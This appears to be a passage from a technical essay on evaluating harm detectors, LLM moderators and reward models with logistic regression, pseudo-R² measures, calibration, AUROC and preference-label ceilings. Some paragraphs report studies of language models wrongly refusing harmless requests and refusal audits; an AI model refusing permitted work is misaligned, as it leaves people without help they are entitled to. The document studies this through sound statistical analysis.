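For A, D is 3.20. The approximation gives 0.57 at a 1% base rate, slightly above the exact 0.54, and 0.40 at 0.1%, which is correct to two decimals. At 0.01%, A's value would be 0.31. The decline is slow because each tenfold drop in the base rate adds only 2.3 to the denominator. The Cox–Snell measure falls almost tenfold with each such drop, and Tjur's eventually does too.

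McFadden's R² is therefore less sensitive to the base rate than most other pseudo-R² measures, but a value from an enriched sample can't be used as an estimate of the deployment value. Detector A scores 0.69 on a balanced sample but 0.40 on traffic with a 0.1% base rate. An evaluator who knows the recall, false-positive rate and deployment base rate can rebuild the error table and compute the deployment value from it.

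Tjur's measure depends on the base rate. In the table, A's value falls from 0.78 to 0.04 because the fitted probabilities shrink when harm becomes rarer. A case that A flags has a 97.8% probability of being harmful on a balanced sample and 4.3% at a 0.1% base rate. The statistician Ernest Shtatland, in a comment under Allison's article, mistakenly describes Tjur's measure as independent of the base rate too. Tjur's definition compares averages within each class, which may make the measure look independent, as informedness is.

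### When the measures rank detectors differently

At a 1% base rate, McFadden's R² is higher for A than for B (0.54 to 0.39), and so is Nagelkerke's (0.55 to 0.40). Tjur's R² is higher for B, at 0.41, than for A, at 0.27.

Tjur's order is the same as that of MCC, for a reason that the algebra makes clear. With a single flag as predictor, the fitted probability takes only two values, which are precision for flagged cases and the share of harmful cases among unflagged ones. Harmful cases get the first value with a frequency equal to recall, and harmless cases get it with a frequency equal to the false-positive rate. The gap between the two averages is then

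Tjur's R² = (recall − false-positive rate) × (precision − share of unflagged cases that are harmful),

or informedness times markedness, which is MCC squared. Efron's measure gives the same number here. All three prefer B at base rates below about 2% and A above that.

The disagreement with McFadden's measure comes from how heavily each one penalises a harmful case that the model considered very unlikely. The next table divides the total loss over 100,000 conversations among the four cells of the error table. McFadden's R² uses log loss, and Efron's uses squared error. (Some columns don't add up exactly because of rounding.)

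| | Log loss, A | Log loss, B | Squared error, A | Squared error, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm caught | 1,047 | 90 | 425 | 14 |
| False alarms | 742 | 178 | 193 | 69 |
| Harm missed | 688 | 2,646 | 100 | 495 |
| Correctly left alone | 100 | 499 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 2,577 | 3,413 | 719 | 580 |
| Null model | 5,600 | 5,600 | 990 | 990 |

B's weakness is the 500 harmful conversations it misses, each of which the model gave a 0.5% probability of harm. A's weakness is that its flags are vague, since a flagged conversation has only a 31.3% probability of harm. Each of B's misses adds 5.3 to the total log loss, while each of A's flags adds 0.62 on average, so a miss counts for more than eight flags. Squared error can't exceed 1 for a single case. A miss adds 0.99 to the total squared error and a flag adds 0.21 on average, so a miss counts for fewer than five flags. This lighter penalty for misses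 is enough to put B ahead on squared error.

The difference becomes more obvious with an overconfident model. Suppose the model for A gave unflagged conversations a one-in-a-million probability of harm instead of the correct 0.10%. The log loss on each of the 100 missed cases would then be 13.8 instead of 6.9, and McFadden's R² would drop from 0.54 to 0.43. Tjur's would rise slightly, from 0.274 to 0.275, because the lower probabilities for harmless conversations increase the gap between the averages. Log loss is strictly proper, so distorting correct probabilities can only worsen it on average. The same is true of squared error, although the increase here is too small to notice. Tjur's measure lacks this property, so it can rise even when the probabilities become less accurate.

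Allison mentions a related objection, which is that adding a predictor to a logistic regression can lower Tjur's R², because the fitting procedure maximises the likelihood instead. He also gives the reply, from a 1985 paper by Tarald Kvålseth, that independence from the fitting method is an advantage when the models under comparison make their predictions in very different ways, such as a logistic regression and a classification tree. But McFadden's formula also needs only probabilities, outcomes and a null model, so an evaluator can apply it to any detector that returns probabilities. (On data that played no part in the fitting, the result can be negative.)

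David Hosmer and Stanley Lemeshow raised a second objection to McFadden's R² in their 1989 textbook on logistic regression. They dismissed it as another way of writing the likelihood-ratio test, which checks whether the predictors help at all. Shtatland and colleagues answer that the measure compares the improvement achieved with the largest improvement possible. The running example supports them, because with ten times as many conversations and the same error rates, the test statistic would be ten times as large but McFadden's R² for A would still be 0.54.

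Shtatland later recommended reporting McFadden's, Tjur's and Efron's measures together. Tjur's and Efron's are equal for a detector that returns only flags, so reporting both adds no information. If the detector returns probabilities, a high Tjur value with a low McFadden value suggests that it separates most cases well but gives a few harmful ones a probability close to zero.

Neither ranking of A and B reflects a service's decision about how serious each error is, because the logarithm and the square each set their own relative weights for the two errors.

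## Testing a detector's scores with logistic regression

The pseudo-R² values for detectors A and B came from a logistic regression with the flag as its only predictor. An evaluator can run the same regression on any score, such as a probability, an LLM judge's rating from 1 to 10, or a raw number with no stated meaning. The regression measures how closely the score follows the human labels and converts each score to a probability of harm.

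Logistic regression works with log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which are 0 for a probability of 50% and about −4.6 for 1%. The model is

log-odds of harm = *a* + *b* × score.

The procedure has five steps:

1. Divide the labelled cases into a fitting set and a held-out set, keeping all cases from the same user or prompt together.
2. If the score is a probability, convert it to log-odds.
3. Estimate *a* and *b* on the fitting set.
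4. On the held-out set, compute the log-likelihood of the fitted model and of a null model that gives every case the fitting set's base rate.
5. Calculate McFadden's R² from the two log-likelihoods.

If the sample is enriched, the evaluator also has to weight the cases back to the real base rate.

The held-out set matters because fitting adapts the model to chance patterns in the sample. On 3,000 random conversations with 30 harmful ones, the null log-likelihood is only −168. Each irrelevant predictor raises the log-likelihood on the fitting data by about 0.5 on average, so twenty of them raise McFadden's R² by about 0.06 on that data and lower it by at least as much on new data. When labels are scarce, evaluators can use cross-validation, which holds out each part of the sample in turn.

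### The detector's own probabilities and refitted ones

If a detector returns probabilities, the evaluator can skip fitting a logistic regression, compute the log-likelihood directly from those probabilities, and compare it with the null model's. This tests both whether the detector separates harmful from harmless cases and whether its probabilities are accurate, a property called calibration. Fitting a regression corrects the probabilities first, so it measures only how much information the scores contain.

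A detector's own probabilities matter if a service uses them directly, for example by flagging everything above a threshold derived from how it weighs missed cases against false alarms. If the service chooses its threshold by testing different ones on labelled traffic, the refitted value is enough.

If the probabilities are perfectly calibrated, *a* = 0 and *b* = 1. A slope *b* below 1 means that the probabilities are too extreme, and a slope above 1 means that they are not extreme enough. The evaluator then fixes *b* at 1 and estimates *a* alone. This gives the calibration intercept, which shows whether the probabilities are too high or too low overall. For the ovarian tumour model, Van Calster and colleagues found a slope of 0.93 and a calibration intercept of 0.81. The spread was about right, but the odds of cancer were typically more than twice what the model had predicted, so a woman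 given a 10% risk had a real risk nearer 20%.

They recommend a calibration plot, which shows the observed share of positive cases at each predicted probability. A single number can hide that a model's predicted probabilities are too high in one range and too low in another.

### Probabilities learned on a balanced sample

Suppose a developer calibrates detector A on equal numbers of harmful and harmless conversations. A flagged conversation then gets a 97.8% probability of harm and an unflagged one gets 9.3%, both correct for that sample. The table shows the log loss if the developer applies these probabilities to the running example's 100,000 conversations, 1% of which are harmful.

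| | Cases | Balanced-sample probability | Log loss | Corrected probability | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm caught | 900 | 97.8% | 20 | 31.3% | 1,047 |
| False alarms | 1,980 | 97.8% | 7,581 | 31.3% | 742 |
| Harm missed | 100 | 9.3% | 238 | 0.10% | 688 |
| Correctly left alone | 97,020 | 9.3% | 9,427 | 0.10% | 100 |
| Total | 100,000 | | 17,265 | | 2,577 |

(One column doesn't add up because of rounding.) The null model's loss is 5,600, so McFadden's R² is 1 − 17,265 / 5,600, or about −2.1. Giving every conversation the base rate as its probability would have been more accurate. The balanced-sample probabilities imply 11,810 harmful conversations, nearly twelve times the real number. Detector B's R² is even lower, at −6.4, because it misses half the harmful conversations and each conversation it doesn't flag gets a 33% probability.

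The correction follows from the odds. A flag from A multiplies the odds of harm by 45. In the balanced sample the starting odds are 1 to 1, but in deployment they are 1 to 99, so every conversation's odds are 99 times too high. Dividing odds by 99 is the same as subtracting ln 99, or 4.6, from the log-odds. In general,

corrected log-odds = log-odds − ln(odds of harm in the sample) + ln(odds of harm in deployment).

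This restores A's McFadden value to 0.54. Every conversation's log-odds fall by the same amount, so the conversations keep their ranking, but any fixed threshold has to be lowered too. The assumed base rate need not be exact. If the developer assumed 2% when the true rate was 1%, A would still score 0.50.

Like class weights, the correction assumes that each class in the sample resembles the same class in deployment. A small random sample of traffic can test this. On that sample, the calibration intercept should be near 0 and the slope near 1 after the correction.

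### Overconfident moderators

In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) tested six general-purpose LLMs as content moderators on about 1,400 items, half of them harmful, from seven public benchmarks. He took each model's probability for the answer "flag" and reported the model's average log loss. Because the items are balanced, the null model gives every item a probability of 50%, which results in a log loss of ln 2, or 0.693. The last column is calculated from that value.

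| Model | Accuracy | Log loss per item | McFadden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 86.4% | 1.534 | −1.21 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 82.7% | 1.506 | −1.17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.5% | 2.441 | −2.52 |
| Mistral-7B | 74.5% | 1.263 | −0.82 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 67.8% | 0.730 | −0.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.6% | 1.422 | −1.05 |

All six models had worse log loss than the null model, including one that was right on 86% of items, because they were extremely confident when they were wrong. OLMo had the best log loss but missed 54% of harmful items, so ranking the models by log loss would mostly have shown which was least overconfident.

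Hu corrected the overconfidence with temperature scaling, which divides each model's log-odds by a constant. The best constants ranged from 2.7 for OLMo to 9.0 for Llama. The correction cut expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, by a factor of 2.8 to 6. It did not change any decisions or the order of the confidence scores.

A change in the base rate still requires the shift in log-odds. Hu suggests that a service can get calibrated thresholds by fitting one temperature on a validation set, but dividing log-odds by a positive constant cannot move a probability from above 50% to below it. The probability for Detector A's flagged conversations needs to fall from 97.8% to 31.3%, and the best temperature would raise the detector's McFadden value only from −2.1 to −1.6.

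### Does the monitor add anything to text length?

A detector can do well by tracking something trivial. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that response length often predicts hallucinations (made-up content) as well as more sophisticated detectors do. (An LLM judge supplied the labels for this analysis, and the paper warns that length may also influence the evaluation methods.) An evaluator considering an expensive monitor should therefore check whether it improves on a word count.

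The standard test compares two nested models, meaning that one contains all the predictors of the other. The smaller model predicts harm from length and the larger one from length and the monitor's score. The likelihood-ratio statistic is

2 × (log-likelihood of the larger model − log-likelihood of the smaller model).

With one added predictor that contributes nothing, it exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time.

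Suppose that 60% of harmful conversations are long, compared with 20% of harmless ones. Detector C reacts only to length, flagging 90% of long conversations and 5% of short ones at random. Detector A works as before, and its errors within each class have nothing to do with length. On the 100,000 conversations the expected results are:

| Predictors | Log-likelihood | McFadden |
|---|---|---|
| None | −5,600 | 0 |
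| C alone | −5,332 | 0.05 |
| Length alone | −5,223 | 0.07 |
| Length and C | −5,223 | 0.07 |
| Length and A | −2,319 | 0.59 |

Detector C adds nothing once length is in the model, although it looks like a working detector when compared with the null model. It catches 56% of the harm and flags 22% of harmless conversations, and its likelihood-ratio statistic against the null model is 536. Detector A raises McFadden's R² by 0.52, and its likelihood-ratio statistic would be about 174 even on a random sample of 3,000 conversations.

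If the smaller model uses length poorly, the monitor will be credited with improvement that length could have provided. *HalluCXR* (2026), a study of AI systems that interpret chest X-rays, found a hallucination rate of 59.1% in the shortest fifth of responses, 34.6% in the next fifth and 97.3% in the longest. Short outputs from one model, BiomedCLIP, caused the high rate in the shortest fifth. A linear term for length would fit this pattern badly, so the smaller model should allow a curve and include which system wrote the response.

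The same study found that a logistic regression on length alone had an AUROC of 0.843, and that adding confidence, type of question and data stratum raised it only to 0.858. (AUROC is the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one.) On narrowly targeted questions, where all responses were short, length did no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.449.

Another check is to compare detectors among responses of similar length. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) did this for a detector that reads a model's internal states. Across four length bands, its AUROC was 0.955–0.980, higher than an external LLM judge's in every band. The paper says this proves that length does not explain the detector's advantage, but the top band ran from 174 to 854 characters, so length could still matter a good deal within it. Among the longest tenth, the detector's lead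 was based on only 31 responses.

A likelihood-ratio test also assumes independent cases, and repeated runs of one prompt are not independent. *RefusalBench* (2026) ran models repeatedly on biological research prompts and used logistic regression to test whether Anthropic's models refused more often than others. Its standard errors allow for correlation between responses to the same prompt, but they don't account for differences among one developer's models, which also limit what a comparison between developers can establish.

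### Separation and unstable coefficients

When harmful cases are few, the regression may have no finite best estimate for a coefficient. Suppose an evaluator labels 1,000 random conversations and finds 10 harmful, and detector B flags five of the harmful ones and nothing else. This could easily happen, since B has a 37% chance of raising no false alarms on the 990 harmless conversations. Every flagged conversation is then harmful, so increasing the flag's coefficient always improves the fit. Statisticians call this separation, or quasi-complete separation when, as here, the unflagged conversations include both harmful and harmless ones.

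Software usually stops at a large coefficient with an enormous standard error. The usual test divides the coefficient by its standard error, so it finds no significant effect even though the evidence for B is strong. The likelihood-ratio statistic still works, and here it is 49.

In 1993 the statistician David Firth proposed a penalty that keeps the coefficients finite. Instead of the log-likelihood, the software maximises

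log-likelihood + ½ × ln(determinant of the information matrix),

where the information matrix measures how precisely the data determine the coefficients. As coefficients run off towards infinity, the data determine them less and less precisely, so the penalty pulls them back. For a single yes/no flag, the result is the same as adding half a case to each cell of the error table. B's odds ratio, the odds of harm with a flag divided by the odds without one, becomes

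(5.5 × 990.5) / (0.5 × 5.5) = 1,981.

The true value is 999. The penalty gives a usable estimate, but there is too little data for a precise one, and an approximate 95% interval runs from about 100 to 40,000. The penalty can also push predicted probabilities of a rare outcome slightly too high, so the evaluator should check calibration afterwards.

Other penalties shrink coefficients towards zero by an amount the analyst chooses. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) used this kind of regularised regression to study when language models wrongly refuse harmless requests. The predictors were the model, the task, the wording and the persona assigned by the prompt. The choice of model mattered most. The largest reported persona coefficient was 2.62, for "Black", or about 14 times the odds of refusal for the reference persona. Because shrinkage biases these coefficients, ordinary confidence intervals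 around them are hard to interpret.

Even without full separation, a nearly empty cell makes a coefficient unstable. Lyu, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch (2026), in *The Domestic Unprotected Zone*, audited how often six chatbots refuse to write justifications of digital abuse. Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed to refuse only 3.4% of 1,600 prompts. In their regressions for systems where non-refusal was rare, one odds ratio was 36.9, with an interval from 5 to 275. Intervals this wide are typical when one group has only a single non-refusal. The effect is probably real, but the true odds ratio could be 5 or 100.

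Tjur's R² in these regressions was 0.097 and 0.089. At a non-refusal rate of 3.4%, a value of 0.09 means that the regression's average predicted probability of non-refusal was about 12% for the prompts that got through and 3% for the others. It could identify riskier kinds of prompt but not predict individual failures. The 1,600 prompts were five rewordings each of 320 scenarios, so they provide less independent evidence than 1,600 unrelated prompts would.

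Evaluators can avoid many of these problems by limiting the number of coefficients. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *An Insight into Security Code Review with LLMs*, use a formula from the statistician Frank Harrell. For a yes/no label it allows

number of cases × base rate × (1 − base rate) / 5

coefficients, or about one for every five harmful cases when harm is rare. A random sample of 3,000 conversations at a 1% base rate can support about six. Enriching the sample helps more than any penalty, and the shift in log-odds then restores the real base rate.

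### AUROC, average precision and the scaled Brier score

AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots recall against the false-positive rate at every threshold. It is 0.5 for a random score and 1 for a perfect one. If a detector returns only a yes-or-no flag and ties count as half, its AUROC equals its balanced accuracy.

Average precision summarises the curve of precision against recall, and evaluators often use it to estimate the area under that curve (AUPRC). It is the sum, over all thresholds, of precision multiplied by the gain in recall from the previous threshold. Random scores give an average precision equal to the base rate.

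The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. For a null model it is base rate × (1 − base rate), which is 0.25 when half the cases are harmful and 0.0099 when 1% are. (Van Calster and colleagues give 0.09 for the 1% case, apparently by mistake.) The scaled Brier score, which compares the model's score with the null model's, equals Efron's R².

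| At a 1% base rate | A | A with balanced-sample probabilities | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| McFadden | 0.54 | −2.08 | 0.39 |
| Scaled Brier | 0.27 | −1.84 | 0.41 |
| AUROC | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Average precision | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.42 |

AUROC and average precision depend only on the order of the scores, so neither detects the bad probabilities. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing all the tumour model's probabilities by 100 would leave both measures unchanged, even though no woman would then reach the threshold for extensive surgery.

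A scores higher on AUROC and McFadden's R², while B scores higher on average precision and the scaled Brier score. On a balanced sample, A scores higher on all four.

Many machine-learning researchers think AUROC misleads when one class is rare. *VAE-Inf* (2026), a paper on detecting rare cases such as card fraud, argues that the abundant normal cases can dominate AUROC, so that even a large improvement in finding the rare class barely changes it. It cites a 2015 paper by Saito and Rehmsmeier to support using the precision–recall curve.

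The explanation is wrong because AUROC compares pairs of one harmful and one harmless case, so raising a flag detector's recall by 10 points adds 0.05 at any base rate. The real problem is that AUROC barely changes when false alarms fall. If A's false-positive rate fell from 2% to 1%, reviewers would see 990 fewer false alarms among the 100,000 conversations. Its precision would rise from 31% to 48% and its average precision from 0.28 to 0.43, but its AUROC would rise only from 0.940 to 0.945.

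In their STRATOS review, Van Calster and colleagues argue that there are no grounds for calling AUROC misleading. It measures how well scores separate the two classes, and how rare a class is is separate from how much harm errors do. No value of AUROC shows that a model is useful, whether or not the classes are balanced. They object that AUPRC ignores true negatives, changes with the base rate and has no clear interpretation. AUPRC is usually lower than AUROC for rare outcomes because it measures something else, so the gap does not mean that AUROC overestimates performance.

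*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) also rejects the claim that AUPRC is generally better for rare outcomes. It shows that AUPRC can favour improvements in groups where positive cases are more common. A content service that chose its detector by AUPRC might therefore improve detection mainly for the communities with the most reported harm.

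STRATOS is right about what AUROC measures, but a service where harm is rare operates at very low false-positive rates, which make up a small part of the curve. Average precision concentrates on that part, but nobody chose how it weights errors. Neither measure is enough to choose between A and B, because that choice depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. STRATOS recommends reporting AUROC with a calibration plot, net benefit and a plot of the predicted probabilities in each class. It considers the scaled Brier score and the likelihood-based R² measures useful for comparing models on the same data.

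### The rule that 0.2 to 0.4 is a strong fit

In *Dementia Through Different Eyes*, Peled-Cohen, Zadok and colleagues (2025) studied which features of speech make people and language models suspect dementia. Volunteers without medical training and three LLMs judged whether the speakers in 514 transcripts of picture descriptions were healthy, and each group's verdict was its majority vote. GPT-4o recorded whether each transcript had certain features, such as short sentences or a mention of the weather, and the researchers fitted logistic regressions on these features.

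| Outcome to predict | McFadden, all data | Cross-validated AUROC | Cross-validated accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical diagnosis | 0.209 | 0.784 | 67.3% |
| LLMs' verdict | 0.527 | 0.921 | 84.1% |
| Volunteers' verdict | 0.058 | 0.625 | 60.1% |

They apply a rule from the 1970s that a McFadden pseudo-R² between 0.2 and 0.4 is strong and comparable to an R² of 0.6–0.8 in linear regression. By this standard, they call the fit good for the diagnosis and very strong for the LLMs.

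The rule makes the diagnosis model look better than it is. About 55% of the transcripts came from people with a diagnosis, so the model's 67.3% accuracy is only about 12 points above always guessing "dementia". The McFadden values also come from the same data used to choose the features and fit the model. The cross-validation kept each patient's transcripts together, but it used features already selected on the full data, so its results are probably somewhat optimistic too.

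The high value for the LLMs shows that the features predict their verdicts, but the verdicts can still be wrong, and the LLMs identified only 60% of the diagnosed cases. GPT-4o also supplied both the features and one of the three votes, which may have strengthened the link between features and verdicts. The volunteers agreed poorly with one another, so their low value may mean that they were inconsistent, as the researchers suggest. It could also mean that they noticed things the features leave out.

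The rule is even less useful when harm is rare, because McFadden's R² depends on the base rate. A detector with 85.4% recall and 85.4% specificity scores 0.40 on a balanced sample, the top of the "strong" range. At a 1% base rate, the same detector scores 0.22, which is still in that range even though 94% of its flags are false alarms.

### Low values beside highly significant tests

Yu and colleagues studied what affects an LLM's ability to find security defects in code. They graded the LLMs' reviews on an ordered scale and modeled the grades with ordinal logistic regression, using 11 predictors such as the length and complexity of the file. Nagelkerke's R² was 0.09 for GPT-4 and 0.11 for DeepSeek-R1. The likelihood-ratio statistics were 107 and 156, both with p-values below 0.0001.

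A model can have a large likelihood-ratio statistic and a small R², because the statistic grows with the number of cases and R² does not. The McFadden values calculated from the published figures are about 0.04 and 0.05, so the predictors removed roughly a twentieth of the uncertainty about review quality, too little for a developer to use them to decide which reviews to trust.

The researchers reply that they wanted to identify influences on performance, not predict it, which is possible even with a low R². For example, the odds of a better GPT-4 review were nearly three times as high when comments in the code mentioned the defect. If few files have such comments, the effect can be large for those files but explain little of the overall variation.

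However, the significance tests are weakened because Yu and colleagues ran each LLM three times and pooled the responses as if they came from different files. If the repeated responses had been identical, the real statistics would be a third as large, and the p-values would be about 0.003 for GPT-4 and 0.01 for DeepSeek-R1. The responses did vary between runs, so the correct values lie between these and the published ones. The predictors as a group probably still matter, but some of the weaker individual findings, such as DeepSeek-R1's better results on code from one of the two software communities, may not be statistically significant.

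## Reward models: accuracy and fit on preference pairs

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model so that its responses earn higher scores from a reward model trained on human preferences. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the score as at best a proxy for the real objective. Developers therefore need to know how closely the scores follow human preferences, and whether following them closely is enough to meet that objective.

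### Logistic regression on score differences

Most reward models use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If two responses have scores s₁ and s₂,

probability that people prefer the first = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s₁ − s₂))).

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. In log-odds the formula is simply

log-odds = s₁ − s₂,

which is a logistic regression on the score difference with no intercept. An intercept would favour whichever response came first, whatever it contained. Without one, swapping the two responses only changes the sign of the log-odds.

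Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, trace the regression version to a 1973 paper by Springall, who assumed each score was a weighted sum of known features. Reward models replace the weighted sum with a neural network. They have to predict scores from the text because most responses appear in only one comparison. Chatbot Arena can estimate a separate score for each of 130 language models because it has more than 1.7 million comparisons between them. One comparison for every two responses is too few to estimate a separate score for each response, and that method would give a new response no score.

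Training minimises the average of

loss = ln(1 + exp(score of rejected response − score of preferred response)),

which is the ordinary log loss. The null model is a coin flip, whose loss is always ln 2, or 0.693, so

McFadden's R² = 1 − loss / ln 2.

Suppose a reward model has a loss of 0.55 on held-out pairs. Its McFadden value is 1 − 0.55 / 0.693, or 0.21. Its Cox–Snell value is 1 − exp(−2 × (0.693 − 0.55)), or 0.25. Dividing the Cox–Snell value by its maximum of 0.75 gives a Nagelkerke value of 0.33.

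Preference datasets often list the preferred response first. If an evaluator passes the pairs to a statistics package in that order, the outcome is "first" every time. The package's usual null model then fits perfectly, with a log-likelihood of zero, so McFadden's R² is undefined. Randomising the order, or using ln 2 per pair as the null model's negative log-likelihood, avoids the problem.

Two reward models with the same accuracy can have very different losses. If a model is right on 75% of pairs and always scores its preferred response 1.1 higher than the other, its McFadden value is 0.19. If the gap were 4 on every pair, its accuracy would be the same, but its loss would be 1.02 and its McFadden value −0.47. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to put responses in the right order, since any increasing transformation of the true scores leaves the same response ranked first.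 The overconfident model is therefore no worse for a developer who only wants the best of several responses.

### Chance for pairs, groups of four and ties

Random guessing is right on half of all pairs, so accuracy corrected for chance is 2 × accuracy − 1. If the reward model must pick the one right response from four, guessing succeeds 25% of the time and the corrected score is (accuracy − 0.25) / 0.75. An accuracy of 80% on pairs and one of 70% on groups of four both give a corrected score of 0.60.

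*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark built mostly from groups of four responses. Its 1,865 prompts cover six domains: factuality, precise instruction following, mathematics, safety, focus (staying on topic) and ties. About 70% of the prompts are previously unreleased questions from real users, so models are less likely to have seen them in training. Reward models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench, which used pairs.

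Some of that drop comes from the format. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 79% across the five domains that use groups of four. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) split each group into three pairs, and Gemini 2.5 Pro got 90% of the pairs right. Correcting for chance gives 0.72 for groups and 0.80 for pairs, which narrows the difference but does not remove it, because in a group of four the right response has to beat three wrong ones at once. A RewardBench 2 score is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper states which format it used.

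The ties domain has 102 prompts with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". The score depends on whether every right answer ranks above every wrong one, and on whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. Random scores almost never meet these conditions. With seven right answers and three wrong ones, the chance of ranking all the right ones on top is 1 in 120. Random guessing therefore averages about 21% over the six domains, rather than 25%.

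Ties also occur when people judge two responses equally good. A reward model hardly ever gives two responses the same score, so if 20% of the labels are ties, its accuracy cannot be much higher than 80%. *DualEval* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which uses a reward model to help rank 18 language models, leaves out pairs whose scores are nearly equal. Leaving out close pairs tends to raise accuracy, so two accuracies are comparable only if the evaluators used the same rule for leaving pairs out.

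*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) keeps the ties and the degrees of preference. Its model learns thresholds on the score difference, so that a difference in the middle band means a tie and differences further out mean "slightly better", "better" and so on. This changes the null model. If 20% of labels are ties and the two responses win equally often otherwise, its loss is 1.05, compared with 0.693 for a coin flip between two outcomes. The researchers report that about 85% of predictions fall within one level of the human label. That figure needs a baseline too, because always guessing a middle level would often come within one level as well.

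### Rare harm in balanced data

Randomising the order within each pair balances the two answers, but harm can still be rare among the pairs. Suppose 100 of 10,000 test pairs concern safety. If a reward model's accuracy on those pairs falls from 90% to 50%, it does no better than chance on them, yet its overall accuracy drops by only 0.4 points. At an overall accuracy of 75%, the 95% margin of error on 10,000 pairs is about 0.8 points, so the drop would be easy to miss.

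McFadden's R² has the same weakness. If the loss on the 100 safety pairs rose from 0.30 to 0.69, the overall value would fall by less than 0.01.

RewardBench 2 weights its six domains equally, so a 40-point fall in the safety score would lower the average by only 6.7 points. Developers with their own test data can report accuracy on safety pairs separately, but they need enough pairs for a precise estimate. With 100 pairs, an accuracy of 90% has a 95% Wilson interval of 83% to 94%.

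Accuracy on safety pairs is different from recall. A pair can contain two harmful responses, and the reward model is scored as correct if it ranks the one people considered less bad higher. The scores also have no common zero point across prompts, because adding 5 to both scores on one prompt leaves the loss unchanged. A score of 2 can therefore mean different things on different prompts, and a fixed threshold might flag harmless responses to one prompt and pass harmful responses to another. To use a reward model as a detector, an evaluator needs labels for individual responses and a logistic regression with an intercept.

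### Ceilings set by disagreement

People often disagree about which response is better, which limits how well even a perfect reward model can score. Suppose 75% of people prefer one response and 25% the other on every pair, and each label comes from one person. Always picking the more popular response gives the highest possible accuracy, 75%. The best possible probabilities, 0.75 and 0.25, have a loss of 0.562, so McFadden's R² cannot exceed 1 − 0.562 / 0.693, or 0.19. Even a perfect model would therefore score just below the range of 0.2 to 0.4 that, by the usual rule, indicates a strong fit.

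The ceiling on McFadden's R² also depends on how disagreement is spread across the pairs. If people agreed unanimously on half the pairs and split evenly on the rest, the best accuracy would still be 75%, but the best McFadden value would be 0.50, because the model could be certain about half the pairs. Collecting more labels for each pair raises the ceiling on accuracy. With a 75–25 split, the majority of five people would favour the more popular response 90% of the time.

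Evaluators can estimate the highest accuracy a reward model can reach on preference labels from how often two people agree. On HH-RLHF, Anthropic's widely used set of preference pairs covering helpfulness and harmlessness, researchers and annotators agreed 63% of the time. If all pairs are equally contentious, the best possible accuracy is about 75%, because two people who each have a 75% chance of choosing the more popular response agree 62.5% of the time. It could be as low as 63% if people are unanimous on some pairs and evenly divided on the others.

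In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) found even less agreement. Fifty online participants chose the same response as the HH-RLHF label only 56.1% of the time, which by the same reasoning puts the ceiling between 56% and 67%. Many of their preferences were also weak. In 200 trials, Wu showed participants the response they had rejected, told them it was their choice and asked them to justify it. They didn't object in 91% of these trials. The participants had made their real choice before the switch, so this result doesn't mean that 91% of preference labels are wrong.

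*TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) uses a graphic design dataset in which two panels of five professional designers compared images from four image generators on nine criteria, such as typography and colour harmony. The paper reports a "leave-one-out" ceiling of 0.741 for how well a single designer predicts the panel's majority. But its formula is the share of votes on the winning side, which includes the designer's own vote. Comparing each designer only with the other four, and counting ties as half, gives about 0.60.

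| Panel's vote | Share of pairs | Agreement with the majority, own vote included | Agreement with the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 17.3% | 100% | 100% |
| 4–1 | 36.1% | 80% | 80% |
| 3–2 | 46.6% | 60% | 30% |
| All pairs | 100% | 0.741 | 0.60 |
| Five people tossing coins | | 0.69 | 0.50 |

The last row shows that five people tossing coins would score 0.69 by the published formula, so 0.741 is only slightly better than chance. The small model that Zhu and colleagues trained on the dataset agreed with the majority on 61.1% of pairs, compared with 54.3% for the best of nine existing systems. The small model is probably about as good as a designer who was not on the panel, though comparing its score with 0.741 makes it seem much worse than a human designer.

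Neither number is a true upper limit for a model. If every pair had the same underlying split of preferences, that split would have to be about 68 to 32 to produce the observed share of 3–2 votes. A model that always picked the more popular image would then match the panel's majority about 82% of the time. Zhu and colleagues consider any accuracy above 78% suspect, which may be too strict.

### What swapped labels do to accuracy and fit

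Wu also tested how wrong labels affect reward models. Wu swapped the "preferred" and "rejected" labels on 10% to 50% of HH-RLHF's 160,800 training pairs, trained reward models on the altered data, and tested them on 8,552 pairs with the original labels.

Swapping a small share of the labels barely changed accuracy. For DeBERTa, a language model with 86 million parameters, accuracy fell by 0.9 points when 10% of the labels were swapped, stayed above 61% with up to 30% swapped, and reached chance only at 50%. The average score gap between preferred and rejected responses shrank much sooner. For DeBERTa, it halved when about 16% of the labels were swapped, and for Gemma-2-2B, a model with two billion parameters, it halved at about 33%.

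The formula for random swaps explains the difference. If a share *p* of people prefer a response, the share of training labels in its favour becomes

0.5 + (1 − 2 × share swapped) × (*p* − 0.5).

This stays above 50% for the more popular response until half of the labels are swapped, so a model with enough data still learns the right order. It just becomes less confident. For pairs on which people split 75 to 25, an ideal model would behave like this:

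| Labels swapped in training | Probability learned | Score gap | Accuracy on original labels | McFadden on original labels | Accuracy if the test labels are swapped too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.75 | 1.10 | 75% | 0.19 | 75% |
| 10% | 0.70 | 0.85 | 75% | 0.18 | 70% |
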